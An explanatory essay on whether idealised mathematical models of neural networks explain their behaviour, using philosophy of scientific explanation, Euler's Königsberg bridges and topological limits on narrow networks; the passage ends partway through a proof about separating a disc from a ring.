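# Whether Idealised Mathematical Models Can Explain Neural Networks

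## Neural networks, idealised models, and predicting versus explaining

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". It contains many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs are mostly right. These networks can recognise images and write text, but why they do it so well still has no generally accepted explanation. Mathematicians and physicists have tried to explain it by studying models that are simpler than any real network. Some of these models accurately predict how real networks behave. Whether they also explain that behaviour depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what counts as an explanation, which philosophers of science have argued about since the 1940s.

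### What a neural network is

A neural network is built from units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a corresponding number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. For example, if a unit using ReLU has weights 2 and −1 and receives the inputs 3 and 4, it computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2 and outputs 2. If it receives 1 and 4, it computes 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2 and outputs 0.

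Units sit side by side in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it as its inputs. The width of a layer is the number of units in it, and the depth of a network is the number of layers. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. A network with one hidden layer of width *n* fits on a single line:

f(x) = (α/n) · [ a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + a₂ max(0, w₂·x) + … + aₙ max(0, wₙ·x) ]

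Here x is the list of inputs, wᵢ is the list of weights of hidden unit i, and wᵢ·x is the weighted sum it computes. aᵢ is the weight that the output gives to that unit, and α is a constant that sets the overall size of the output. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses this network in a small demonstration with two inputs and 200 hidden units, for a total of 600 weights. Large modern systems stack many layers and have hundreds of billions of weights.

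Training is the search for good weights. It usually starts from random ones. The computer runs the network on a set of examples with known answers, the training data, and calculates the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the answers. It then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew a little, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is gradient descent:

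θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, ∇L for the list of slopes of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which controls the step size. When researchers write that a network "learns" something, they mean that repeated steps of this kind have changed its weights so that its outputs fit the data better.

A network could achieve a low loss on its training data by, in effect, memorising the answers, so researchers hold back some examples, the test data, to check it on. A network generalises when it performs accurately on data it was not trained on. Networks often generalise well even when they are overparameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable numbers than training examples, as the 600-weight network would if it had only 100 examples to learn from. This is surprising because such a flexible function would be expected to fit chance features of its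 training data and do badly on new data. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, considers it an open problem why many large networks generalise well.

Explaining how neural networks learn is an open problem, even though nothing about the process is hidden. Simon and colleagues list four ingredients of a deep learning system (the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule) and point out that researchers can write down all four and record every weight at every step. They attribute the difficulty to complexity. Most people could read a complete log of a training run and still not know why the run went as it did.

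### Three facts to explain

The question of why a neural network does what it does can mean several things. When a bank's network rejects a loan application, for example, the applicant wants to know why that network gave that one output. A useful answer might name the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision, and much practical work on explaining AI aims at answers of this type.

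A researcher may instead want to explain an ability or a training pattern of one network. For example, they may ask why a small network trained on clock arithmetic gives correct answers to sums that were not in its training data, or why its loss stayed level for a long time and then dropped.

The surprising fact may also be a regularity found across many networks. The standard example is generalisation in overparameterised networks, which occurs with both images and text and in networks of quite different design. Räz gives another example, which is that gradient descent often ends at or near the lowest loss available. This is surprising because gradient descent uses only the immediate slope, so it could easily stop at a setting of the weights where every small change makes the loss worse, although much better settings exist elsewhere. Räz also suggests saying what the surprising fact contrasts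 with. "Why do networks generalise, as opposed to overfitting?" requires a different answer from "Why do they generalise on these data and fail on those?"

The debate over idealised models is mainly about networks' abilities, training patterns and regularities. A theorem about very wide networks does little to help a loan applicant understand the decision on their application. But a dispute about explaining single outputs also matters for the broader debate. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that complexity never makes a thing less explainable. On their view, if a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from a hundred smaller laws that together entail that law, and the longer deduction is harder to understand but no less an explanation. Räz disagrees, holding that people must be able to grasp an explanation, at least in principle and with training,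 and that the entire history behind an output is too large for that.

If Erasmus and colleagues are right, the full calculation already explains a single output, and a simplified model can only make that explanation easier to follow. Their argument is less helpful for regularities across networks, because the full calculation for one network does not explain why thousands of others, with different weights and data, behave in the same way.

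Explaining a network is also different from using it to explain the world. If a network forecasts storms from satellite images, one can ask why it is accurate or whether it gives meteorologists any insight into storms. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) is fairly cautious about the second question. He argues that a network would have to contain an explanation to provide such insight in the full sense, and that scientists typically don't know whether it does. The two tasks are related, since Räz notes that an account of why networks generalise might help to show when a network is right for the wrong reasons. But the dispute over idealised models is about explaining the network itself.

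### Idealisation and abstraction

Every mathematical treatment of a network simplifies it, and philosophers distinguish two ways of doing so. An abstraction leaves out details without adding anything false, while an idealisation assumes something known to be false of the real system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives an example of each from physics. A model that describes only the position of each planet over time is an abstraction. A model of motion on an ice rink that sets friction to zero is an idealisation, because real ice has a little friction.

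For networks, a graph of the loss after each training step is an abstraction. The graph omits all the individual weights, and what remains is true. A linear network is an idealisation. Theorists obtain one by deleting the function max(0, ·) from the formula above, which leaves

f(x) = (α/n) · [ a₁ (w₁·x) + … + aₙ (wₙ·x) ] = [ (α/n)(a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ) ] · x

The last bracket is one list of numbers, so the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, however many hidden units it has. Doubling the input always doubles the output. Networks in practical use don't behave this way. The linear network is still interesting because the weights a and w multiply each other, which keeps its training complicated. Simon and colleagues report that it keeps many of the characteristic behaviours of deep learning.

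Omission is harder to separate from falsehood in mathematics than in words. Godfrey-Smith (2006) makes this point about friction in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*. A speaker can leave friction unmentioned, but an equation of motion with no friction term describes motion without friction. Similarly, theorists who don't care about the size of the training steps in gradient descent often let the steps shrink to zero, and the resulting equation describes a perfectly smooth training process that no computer carries out.

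A single model can also contain both an abstraction and an idealisation. Godfrey-Smith's example is the simplest model of natural selection, which tracks how common the variants of one gene are (an abstraction) in a population of infinite size (an idealisation). Usage varies, though, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright, who let an abstraction include falsehoods, for instance by neglecting a factor that has real effects. The division between abstraction as omission and idealisation as falsehood still dominates the literature, according to *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* (Stuart and Kozlov, 2024).

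Leaving things out does not threaten an explanation, since any explanation omits nearly everything, but falsehood looks more serious. An explanation is supposed to identify what is responsible for a fact, and it is not obvious how a feature that the network lacks could be responsible for anything the network does. Godfrey-Smith would reply that idealised descriptions are often approximately true, and that their worth depends on their purpose. Simon and colleagues defend models of infinitely wide networks by comparing them to the ideal gas law, which comes from a calculation with infinitely many particles but accurately describes real, finite quantities of gas. The comparison shows that a false assumption can lead to accurate results. But accurate results alone do not show that a model explains what a network does, as two old examples make clear.

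### Predicting without explaining

A sharp drop in a barometer's reading reliably predicts a storm but does not explain it. A fall in air pressure causes both, so forcing the needle down by hand would not produce a storm. The storm lacks counterfactual dependence on the reading, meaning that it would not have been different if only the reading had been different.

The same mistake is easy to make with neural networks. Suppose an engineer finds that a low loss after the first hour of training reliably predicts a low loss at the end. A well-chosen learning rate might produce both. The early loss would then predict the final loss very well without explaining it.

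The flagpole makes trouble for derivations as well as forecasts. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain a fact is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the deduction needs. Take a vertical pole of height h on level ground, with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow has length

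s = h / tan θ

A 10-metre pole with the sun at 30 degrees casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres, and the derivation seems to explain why the shadow is that long. The pole is 10 metres high because somebody made it that height, but its height can also be deduced from the shadow, the angle and the same law of light, by rearranging the equation as h = s · tan θ. This second deduction meets every condition that Hempel and Oppenheim set, yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* observes, it does not seem explanatory.

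Equations about networks can also be solved in either direction. If a correct formula links a network's width to its test error, one can calculate the width from the error. But the error cannot be the reason for the width, because the engineer chose the width before training began.

A deduction can also fail to explain its conclusion because it includes an irrelevant premise. For example, no man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so John Jones does not become pregnant. The logic is sound, but the pills are irrelevant because men don't become pregnant whether or not they take them. A proof about neural networks could have the same defect if it assumed enormous width but the result held at any width.

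Many philosophers conclude that an explanation must cite causes. The pole causes the shadow, and falling pressure causes the storm. This requirement handles those examples, but it doesn't settle the case of neural networks, because theorems aren't causes and Räz, like many others, accepts that some explanations are mathematical rather than causal. Mathematical explanations need another way to distinguish derivations that explain from those that don't.

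The question is whether mathematical models that are false of every real network can explain what real networks do, or only describe and predict it. One view is that mathematical necessity can explain some facts about networks, which hold because a theorem rules out any alternative, just as no walk through old Königsberg could cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. A second view, to which Simon and colleagues come closest, is that solvable models explain, because a simplified network whose training can be worked out exactly reveals the mechanisms at work in real ones. The sceptical view is that idealised models don't explain, because they show at most how a network could come to behave as it does, not whether real networks behave that way for the same reasons.

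## What the Königsberg bridges teach about mathematical explanation

The Prussian city of Königsberg, now Kaliningrad in Russia, lay on both banks of the river Pregel and on two islands, Kneiphof and Lomse. In the 18th century it had seven bridges. Four ran from Kneiphof to the banks, two ran from Lomse to the banks, and one joined the islands, according to Matematizou's *The seven bridges of Königsberg*. Residents wondered whether a walk could cross every bridge exactly once. Scientific American's *How a classic bridge-crossing puzzle inspired new math* reports that the mathematician Leonhard Euler at first replied that the problem had little to do with mathematics. But in 1736 he showed that no such walk was possible.

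Philosophers often treat the Königsberg bridges as a standard example of mathematics explaining a physical fact, although Rizza notes that some dispute whether the mathematics itself explains it. The case is useful because the proof is short and we can inspect every part of it.

### The proof, and what happened to the bridges

The only things that matter are how many bridges each piece of land has and which pieces each bridge joins. Mathematicians draw such a layout as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, with a point for each piece of land and a line for each bridge.

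| Land mass | Bridges in 1736 | Crossings today |
|---|---|---|
| Kneiphof | 5 | 3 |
| Lomse | 3 | 3 |
| North bank | 3 | 2 |
| South bank | 3 | 2 |

On a walk that crosses every bridge exactly once, the walker arrives by one bridge and leaves by another each time she passes through a land mass. This pairs up the bridges everywhere except where the walk starts and ends. If it starts and ends on different land masses, each of those two has one unpaired bridge, so they have an odd number of bridges and all the others have an even number. If it starts and ends on the same land mass, the first and last bridges make a pair, and every land mass has an even number. Such a walk is therefore possible only if zero or two land masses have an odd number of bridges. Königsberg had four, so the walk was impossible there. Conversely, if all the land masses are connected and zero or two of them have an odd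 number of bridges, such a walk exists.

Bombing in the Second World War destroyed two of the bridges. A highway later replaced two others, leaving five crossings at the old sites. Kneiphof lost one of its two bridges to each bank, so only the two islands still have an odd number of bridges. The walk is now possible by going from Kneiphof to the north bank, Lomse, the south bank, back to Kneiphof and then to Lomse. These changes were therefore a test of the counterfactual claim that a different layout would have allowed the walk.

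The walk became possible because of which bridges were destroyed, not simply because there were fewer. If the bombs had instead destroyed both bridges between Kneiphof and the north bank, the total would still have been five, but the walk would have remained impossible. Kneiphof would have had three bridges, the north bank one, and the other two land masses three each, so all four numbers would still have been odd.

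### Four accounts of why this explains

In *A Role for Mathematics in the Physical Sciences*, Pincock (2007) calls this an abstract explanation, one that appeals mainly to formal relations among the parts of a physical system. On his view the bridges have the structure of the graph, because each land mass corresponds directly to a point and each bridge to a line. Nobody has to choose a unit to count the five bridges that end on Kneiphof, whereas a body's temperature is 40 only because people chose the Celsius scale. Pincock adds that if the bridges turned to gold, an explanation based on their microscopic physics might fail, but Euler's would still apply.

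One difficulty is that a physical system has many structures. The distances between Königsberg's churches also formed a structure, but it explains nothing about the walk. In *Problem-Driven Mathematical Explanations In Science*, Baker explores linking mathematics to problems instead of directly to physical things. A problem about crossing bridges gives a reason to choose the graph of bridges over the map of churches.

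In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, Lange (2013) argues that such explanations work by showing that an outcome was necessary. In one of his examples, a mother tries to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, and fails because 3 does not divide 23. Lange accepts that the number of strawberries is a cause of her failure, since she would have succeeded with 24. But he argues that the explanation works by showing that she could not have succeeded even if the laws governing particular causes, such as the law of gravity, had been different, and not by describing causes.

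Lange's double pendulum shows what this adds to a causal explanation. It consists of one pendulum hanging from the end of another, and it has at least four positions in which it can stay at rest. A physicist can show this by writing down the forces and solving for the positions where they balance. Lange also gives an explanation that needs no details of the forces. Two angles fix the pendulum's position, and each angle comes back to its starting value after a full turn, so the possible positions form the surface of a torus (the shape of a ring doughnut). The pendulum can rest wherever its energy is level on this surface, which happens at minima, maxima and saddle points. A theorem about smooth functions on a torus relates their numbers:

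minima − saddle points + maxima = 0

There is at least one minimum and one maximum, so there are at least two saddle points, and therefore at least four resting positions. The same argument covers a pendulum with uneven weights and springs attached. Calculating the forces separately for each pendulum would make it look like a coincidence that both have at least four resting positions, and Lange concludes that only the argument from the torus explains what they have in common. The argument uses one law of nature, Newton's second law, to link rest with balanced forces. Lange allows this because the law would hold whatever particular forces existed.

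Other philosophers explain the bridges through counterfactual dependence. On this approach, an explanation shows how the fact to be explained would have changed if something else had changed. James Woodward developed the approach for causal explanation, but Barrantes points out in *Structural Explanations* that Woodward also allows it where the dependence is not causal. Barrantes adds that several others have taken up this idea, including Daniel Kostić, who has a general theory of topological explanation. Alexander Reutlinger, for instance, holds that Euler's theorem supports the claim that people would not have failed to cross every bridge exactly once if every part of Königsberg had had an even number of bridges. When the bombs destroyed two bridges, the new walk became possible as soon as the layout changed, rather than as a later physical effect.

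In *Euler's Königsberg*, Räz (2017), who later worked on explaining neural networks, finds three different solutions in Euler's paper. He proposes that an explanation is good to the degree that it provides relevant information, which comes from knowing the graph's structure. He suggests measuring this information by computational complexity (roughly, how much calculation a method takes) and logical strength (how much follows from a result).

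*Explanatory Information in Mathematical Explanations of Physical Phenomena* (Barrantes 2020) sets out two of Euler's solutions, which show how much arguments for the same conclusion can differ. Both describe a walk as a list of letters, one for each land mass in the order visited. A walk over seven bridges has eight letters. A land mass with an odd number k of bridges must appear (k + 1)/2 times, so Kneiphof must appear three times and the other three land masses twice each. That requires nine letters, but the list has only eight.

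This argument settles the question for Königsberg alone. For a general town, let n be the number of bridges and o the number of land masses with an odd number of bridges. Let r be 1 if the walk starts on a land mass with an even number, and 0 if not. If h stands for the number of bridges at each odd land mass and k for the number at each even one, counting the letters gives

sum of all (h + 1)/2 + sum of all k/2 + r = n + 1

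Each bridge has two ends, so all the h's and k's together add up to 2n. Doubling both sides and cancelling 2n leaves

o + 2r = 2

Since r is either 0 or 1, o must be 2 or 0, but Königsberg had o = 4. The general solution does well on both of Räz's measures because it requires only a count of the bridges at each land mass and applies to every town. Trying every route through Königsberg would also show that the walk was impossible there, but not whether it was possible in other towns.

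### The direction problem

A valid deduction can reverse the order of explanation, as when someone deduces a flagpole's height from its shadow. Craver and Povich (2017) show in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* that each of Lange's examples can be reversed in the same way. Suppose Marta walks through a town and crosses every bridge exactly once. By Euler's theorem, zero or two of the town's land masses must have an odd number of bridges. Her walk is excellent evidence about the layout but does not explain it, because whoever built the bridges determined the layout.

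Lange's appeal to necessity can't exclude this backward argument, because both the backward and forward arguments use the same theorem. Craver and Povich describe a tension between three claims: some natural facts have distinctively mathematical explanations, mathematical explanations have no direction, and explanations of natural facts do have one. They suggest that facts about the natural world supply the direction. A town's layout limits the walks that people can take through it, but a walk does not determine the layout.

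According to *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (Povich 2020), Lange has replied that his account already excludes the backward cases. When people ask why nobody can cross every bridge in Königsberg exactly once, they take the arrangement of the bridges as part of what they are asking about. Marta's walk is not part of what they are asking about when they ask why a town has its layout. Lange uses the same idea to reject the explanation that planets move in ellipses because each orbit keeps the sum of its distances from two fixed points constant, and any such curve is an ellipse. The mathematics is correct, but keeping that sum constant is not part of what it means to be a planet's orbit.

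Craver and Povich had anticipated this defence. Someone could ask why orbits that keep the sum constant are ellipses, which would make the property part of the question. Similarly, someone could ask why Terry has no trefoil knot (a knot that can't be undone without cutting the string) in the shoelace he untied. His success in untying it is then part of the question, but it still doesn't explain what kind of knot he had. Povich argues that Lange leaves the crucial notion obscure, and that blocking the backward cases in a principled way would commit Lange to a strong realism about essence, the view that things have natures that don't depend on how anyone describes them.

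In later work, Pincock has suggested that the explanation instead gets its direction from the fact that the physical bridges depend on the abstract graph whose structure they have, and not the reverse. Barrantes objects that the layout and the impossibility of the walk are both features of the physical town, so the relation between town and graph can't settle whether the layout explains the impossibility or vice versa. He finds the direction in Euler's reasoning. Euler traced the impossibility to a fact that does not depend on which walks are possible, namely that a bridge joins two pieces of land.

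The bombing suggests a simpler answer. People can change which walks are possible by changing the bridges, but they cannot change the bridges by taking a walk. The same asymmetry holds between a flagpole and its shadow. This answer supports Craver and Povich on the main point, because it relies on knowledge of how the world works that the theorem does not contain.

### How much the question takes for granted

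If the questioner may take some physical facts as given, it is unclear how many are allowed. Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?*, argue that Lange's examples look mathematical only because the question already includes the causal facts. For example, the usual explanation of why honeybees build hexagonal cells combines a theorem with a fact about evolution. Hexagons divide a flat surface into equal areas with the least total boundary, and bees gain an advantage by saving wax. Lange counts this explanation as causal. But if the question is why bees build hexagons given that they build the most efficient combs, the explanation needs only the theorem and counts as mathematical.

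Jha and colleagues also accuse Lange of drawing the line between mathematical and causal explanations inconsistently. At any moment, two points on exactly opposite sides of the Earth have the same temperature and pressure. Lange thinks this fact has a mathematical explanation, because it follows from a theorem about continuous functions on a sphere. But he counts deriving the bell-shaped spread of a gas from the symmetry of its diffusion as a causal explanation. Both derivations rely on physical assumptions. The first assumes that temperature and pressure vary continuously, and the second assumes that the gas spreads in the same way in every direction. Jha and colleagues conclude that either every application of mathematics becomes a mathematical explanation once someone rewords the question suitably, or all such explanations are really causal. Craver and Povich make a similar point about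 the flagpole. If one takes for granted the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, only trigonometry is left to explain the shadow.

Lange (2025), in *Defending “Distinctively Mathematical” Scientific Explanations*, denies the charges that his account is inconsistent, that it makes mathematical explanations too common to teach anything about explanation, and that he manipulates the facts to be explained.

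The objection is much stronger for honeycombs than for bridges, because taking facts as given is harmless only if they were not part of what needed explaining. Someone who asks about the Königsberg walk already means that the bridges stay where they are and that the walker follows a continuous path on land and bridges. Lange notes that if a bridge collapsed during an attempt, the attempt would not count as a crossing of that arrangement. Taking these facts as given therefore leaves out nothing the questioner wanted to know. But the reworded question about bees includes the assumption that they build efficiently, which is a large part of what a biologist would want explained.

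### Failed walks, impossible walks and the need for a proof

Barrantes points out that some philosophers use the bridges to explain why a particular person, or everyone so far, failed to complete the walk, while others use them to explain why the walk was impossible. He argues that the theorem explains only the impossibility.

Marta might have failed because she got tired after two bridges. In that case she would have failed on any layout, so her failure would not have depended on the graph. Barrantes compares her to a woman who spends an afternoon reading in a comfortable room without realising that the door is locked. The locked door guarantees that she stays, but she would have stayed anyway, so it doesn't fully explain why she did.

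One could reply that everyone understands the question to be about a walker who keeps trying and doesn't fall asleep. Barrantes answers that a persistent walker can still fail where a successful route exists. In present-day Kaliningrad, a walker who always starts from a river bank will never find one, because every successful route starts on one island and ends on the other. Barrantes also sees no reason to bring in the walker's psychology and then exclude it when the question could be about the possible paths.

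This limits what a theorem about a class of systems can explain about one of its members. A theorem showing that no network of a certain kind could do a task would explain why the task was impossible for such networks. One such network's failure would not necessarily have the same explanation, since its engineers might have stopped training too early.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the explanation needs a proof of Euler's theorem. Someone could look up the theorem in a textbook, count the bridges and deduce that the walk is impossible. Alan Baker holds that this is enough, because scientists who use a theorem only need to know that somebody has proved it. Lange agrees, and remarks that the strawberry explanation contains no proof that 3 does not divide 23. Mark Steiner and Mark Colyvan instead require a proof that explains why the theorem is true. Räz's earlier preprint, *Mathematical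 Explanations in Euler's Königsberg*, defends a version of their view.

Barrantes takes a position between these views. He thinks that quoting the theorem is not enough, because a true theorem can contain an irrelevant condition. For example, it is true that a connected town allows the walk if and only if either zero or two land masses have an odd number of bridges, or the bridge counts of all the land masses add up to no more than 2. The last condition is redundant, since any town that meets it also meets the first. But deducing the impossibility from this version requires mentioning that Königsberg's counts add up to more than 2, which is as irrelevant as John Jones's birth-control pills. Euler's reasoning shows that the condition is irrelevant because it never uses it. Barrantes therefore asks for the reasons why the theorem holds of bridges and land, but he doesn't require a proof that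 meets a further standard of explanatoriness within mathematics.

His argument is convincing for theorems that might include unnecessary assumptions. A theorem about neural networks may have a dozen technical assumptions, and only the proof, or a better theorem, shows which ones the result needs. The statement that 3 does not divide 23 is unlikely to include an irrelevant condition, so leaving out its proof loses little.

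### Five tests for a mathematical explanation

The disputes about Königsberg provide five tests that can be applied to other cases. No single account supports all of them equally.

1. The structure test is whether the system has the structure that the mathematics describes. Pincock's account depends on this. Baker's point about the many structures of any physical system shows that passing the test is not enough, and those who think that false models can explain reject it as a strict requirement.

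2. The dependence test is whether the outcome would have been different if the structure had been different in the relevant way. Woodward, Reutlinger and Barrantes all support it. Lange accepts that such counterfactual claims are often true, but denies that they are what gives a mathematical explanation its force.

3. The direction test is whether the structure explains the outcome and not the other way round. Craver and Povich press this test, and Barrantes and Lange also want to exclude the backward cases, although they disagree about how. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen is an exception. He argues that if somebody builds a flagpole so that its shadow will have a certain length at a certain hour, the length of the shadow explains the height of the pole. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon reply that the builder's wishes explain the height, and the shadow itself does not.

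4. The necessity test is whether the outcome must follow, given the structure. This is Lange's test. Jha and colleagues reject it as the mark of a separate kind of explanation, because they trace the apparent necessity to causal facts that the question takes for granted. Craver and Povich suggest that mathematical necessity limits what any mechanism can do, so that it is one aspect of causal explanations as well. An account based on counterfactual dependence can do without this test.

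5. The generality test is whether the same account covers other cases for the same reason. Pincock supports it with his golden bridges, Lange with his two pendulums, and Räz with his measure of logical strength. A critic could answer that only microscopic physics explains, so that each failed walk has its own explanation, namely the point where the walker had to cross some bridge again. Pincock considers this reply, which he bases on Hartry Field's attempt to do physics without numbers, and calls it crude because it dismisses a kind of explanation that scientists regularly use. Even supporters of generality disagree about which kinds of it matter.

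Euler's explanation of why the walk is impossible passes all five tests and makes no false assumptions. The graph is an abstraction that leaves out the bridges' length, materials and traffic, but everything it includes is exactly true of the town. Pincock distinguishes such cases from what Robert Batterman calls asymptotic explanations, which rely on equations derived by letting some quantity go to zero or infinity.

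Most mathematical models of neural networks, by contrast, are idealisations. A theorem about infinitely wide networks is as certain as Euler's, but real networks have finite width and lack the structure it assumes, so its conclusion doesn't necessarily hold for them. The Königsberg case therefore directly supports only explanations that use theorems whose assumptions real networks satisfy.

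## The view that mathematical necessity explains what networks do

Some theorems about neural networks have assumptions that real networks can satisfy. For instance, a theorem may concern networks with two units in each layer, which anyone can build. People who think mathematical necessity explains facts about networks rely mainly on such theorems. Two philosophers have recently defended versions of this view. Stefan Buijsman argues that all explanations of a network's behaviour are mathematical, because the network is itself a mathematical object. Marcin Rabiza makes the narrower claim that some facts about a network depend on the shape of the network or of its data.

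### Networks as mathematical objects

In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman points out that textbooks introduce a machine-learning system as a function that a procedure fits to pairs of inputs and outputs. The same function can run on many computers, so it can't be identical to what happens on any one chip. A machine-learning system is also software, which several philosophers of computing regard as abstract. If a memory fault corrupts a calculation, the computer has failed to follow the program, but the program has not changed.

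Erasmus and colleagues take the opposite approach, describing a mammogram-reading network as a series of causal processes in which signals pass from layer to layer. Buijsman accepts that these processes occur on the chip. But he thinks that people who ask about a network's output want to understand the mathematical function it computes, and that the events on the chip are just one way of computing it.

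If networks are abstract, we need to explain what it means to say that an output would have been different, since nothing could have made a mathematical truth such as 2 + 2 = 4 false. The problem is small for questions about inputs, because a function already has values for other inputs. Buijsman concludes that outputs depend counterfactually on inputs, and that the function depends counterfactually on its training data, though neither dependence is strictly causal. For example, some face-recognition systems were much less accurate on darker skin because most of their training images showed lighter skin, and more representative data reduced the gap.

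### Order of calculation and the direction problem

The direction problem with the bridges also arises here. Engineers can calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen output, and they can often deduce from a trained network which data it learned from. But a bank's rejection of a loan doesn't explain the applicant's income, even if someone can deduce the income from the rejection.

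Some philosophers reply that many different inputs lead to the same output, so the output doesn't determine the input. Buijsman finds this inadequate, because once an engineer has defined what counts as the smallest change, the tools return a single input. He argues instead that calculations have an order. A computer needs the training data before it can adjust the weights, and the input before it can calculate the output. Changing an early value changes the later ones, but overwriting the output at the end doesn't change the input.

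Two simple programs can test this answer. One calculates y = 2x + 1 from x, and the other calculates x = (y − 1)/2 from y. Both express the same mathematical relation but calculate in opposite directions, so the direction comes from the program and not from the relation. Buijsman can accept this, since he thinks of software as a specification of steps, but it weakens the idea that a network is simply a function.

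Order in time is not enough either. A program might print the date before it decides on a loan, but the date would not explain the decision. As Buijsman recognises, the computer must use one value to determine the other. He traces this to causal links in the machines that run the program, which supports Craver and Povich's claim that facts about the natural world supply the direction of explanation.

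Buijsman admits that his answer fails for theorems that limit every system of some kind. One of his examples concerns fairness. Suppose a test labels people as carriers or non-carriers of a disease. Let p be the fraction of a group who carry the disease, t the fraction of carriers whom the test labels as carriers, and u the fraction of non-carriers whom it labels as carriers by mistake. The fraction of the whole group that it labels as carriers is

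tp + u(1 − p) = u + (t − u)p

Suppose a network tests for a disease, labelling a fraction t of carriers and a fraction u of non-carriers as carriers. If t and u are the same for women and men but the disease is more common in one group, the test must label different fractions of women and men as carriers, however well the network is trained. The only exception is t = u, when the test is useless. For example, if t = 0.9, u = 0.1, and 20% of women and 10% of men carry the disease, the test labels 26% of women and 18% of men as carriers.

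This explanation is exact and involves no idealisation, but it doesn't include any order of calculation. It can also be reversed, since someone could deduce from the 26% and 18% that more women carry the disease. Buijsman concludes that mathematical explanations get their direction from several sources. The source here is the same as for the bridges, because curing people would change the labels but not the other way round.

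Buijsman also suggests that a constraint might explain why large networks generalise. According to the information bottleneck theory of Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, every method of prediction must trade accuracy against the amount of information it keeps about the input. They observed networks that first stored more and more information and then discarded what was irrelevant to the prediction. Only the trade-off is mathematically necessary, though. The evidence that networks balance it well comes from observing their training, so necessity alone doesn't explain why they generalise.

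### Kostić's four conditions

Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, looks for explanations in topological properties. These are properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as having a hole, or properties of a graph that don't depend on how someone draws it. He adopts four conditions from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. The fact that a has the topological property F explains why b has the property G if and only if:

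1. a has F.
2. b has G, which is an empirical property.
3. If a had had a different property F′ instead of F, b would have had G′ instead of G.
4. The fact that a has F answers the question of why b has G.

Here a and b can be the same thing, such as a network. The third condition is the dependence test from the bridges example, which excludes mere correlations. Rabiza accepts several kinds of support for it, including experiments, simulations, a plausible account of how the system works, and mathematical proof. The conditions also exclude many reversed explanations, because F has to be topological and G empirical. But this fixes the direction of explanation by definition and doesn't explain why it runs that way.

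### One class on both sides of another

Rabiza's clearest example comes from Olah (2014), in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*. The inputs are single numbers, and the network has to sort them into two classes:

A = [−1/3, 1/3]

B = [−1, −2/3] together with [2/3, 1]

A network of any depth can have just one unit in each hidden layer. Suppose each unit also adds a constant to its weighted input, then applies ReLU or tanh, an S-shaped curve. Both functions are monotone, meaning that their output never falls when their input rises. Each layer therefore either preserves the order of numbers or reverses it, although it may make some of them equal. The same is true of any chain of such layers.

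Let g(x) be the network's output for the input x. Since the network keeps or reverses the order of its inputs, g(0) must lie between g(−1) and g(1), inclusive. The network classifies x by whether g(x) is above or below some threshold, so if it puts −1 and 1 in class B, it must put 0 there too. But 0 belongs to A, so the network makes at least one mistake, whatever its weights and however many layers it has.

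Two units in one hidden layer are enough. In Olah's solution, one switches on when x is above −1/2 and the other when x is above 1/2.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −2/3 (class B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1/3 to 1/3 (class A) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2/3 to 1 (class B) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two ReLU units can also separate the two classes, because max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is the distance of x from zero. That distance is at most 1/3 for class A and at least 2/3 for class B.

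Rabiza argues that the case meets Kostić's conditions: the network has one hidden unit, it fails to classify the data accurately, it would have succeeded with two or more, and the number of units is the answer to the question of why it failed. His version of the third condition is too strong, because a second unit makes success possible but doesn't guarantee it. Training may still end at bad weights. Olah notes that it can be very hard for narrow networks to separate two entangled spirals even when a solution exists. The number of units determines only whether success is possible, which is the limit that Barrantes set on Euler's theorem.

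The explanation has to include that the units are monotone, as well as how many there are. A single unit that squares its input, and so isn't monotone, can separate the classes, because x² is at most 1/9 for A and at least 4/9 for B. Rabiza also describes the units as smooth, but the proof doesn't use smoothness, and it holds for ReLU, which has a sharp corner. Smoothness is therefore as irrelevant here as birth-control pills are to why John Jones doesn't get pregnant.

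### A disc inside a ring

Olah's next example has two inputs, so each data point lies in a plane. Class A is the disc of points less than 1/3 from the centre, and class B is the ring of points between 2/3 and 1 from it. He claims that a network can't separate the two classes perfectly unless some layer has at least three units.

His proof covers layers of two tanh units. The weights of such a layer form a 2 × 2 matrix. If this matrix has an inverse, the layer stretches and bends the plane without tearing it or merging any points, so the ring still surrounds the disc. The network's last step divides the plane with a straight line. If the whole ring is on one side of the line, the disc inside it is on that side too, so the line can't separate them.

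If the matrix has no inverse, there is a direction in which the layer maps every line to a single point. Any such line through the disc also passes through the ring, so the layer merges points of A with points of B, and no later layer can separate them.

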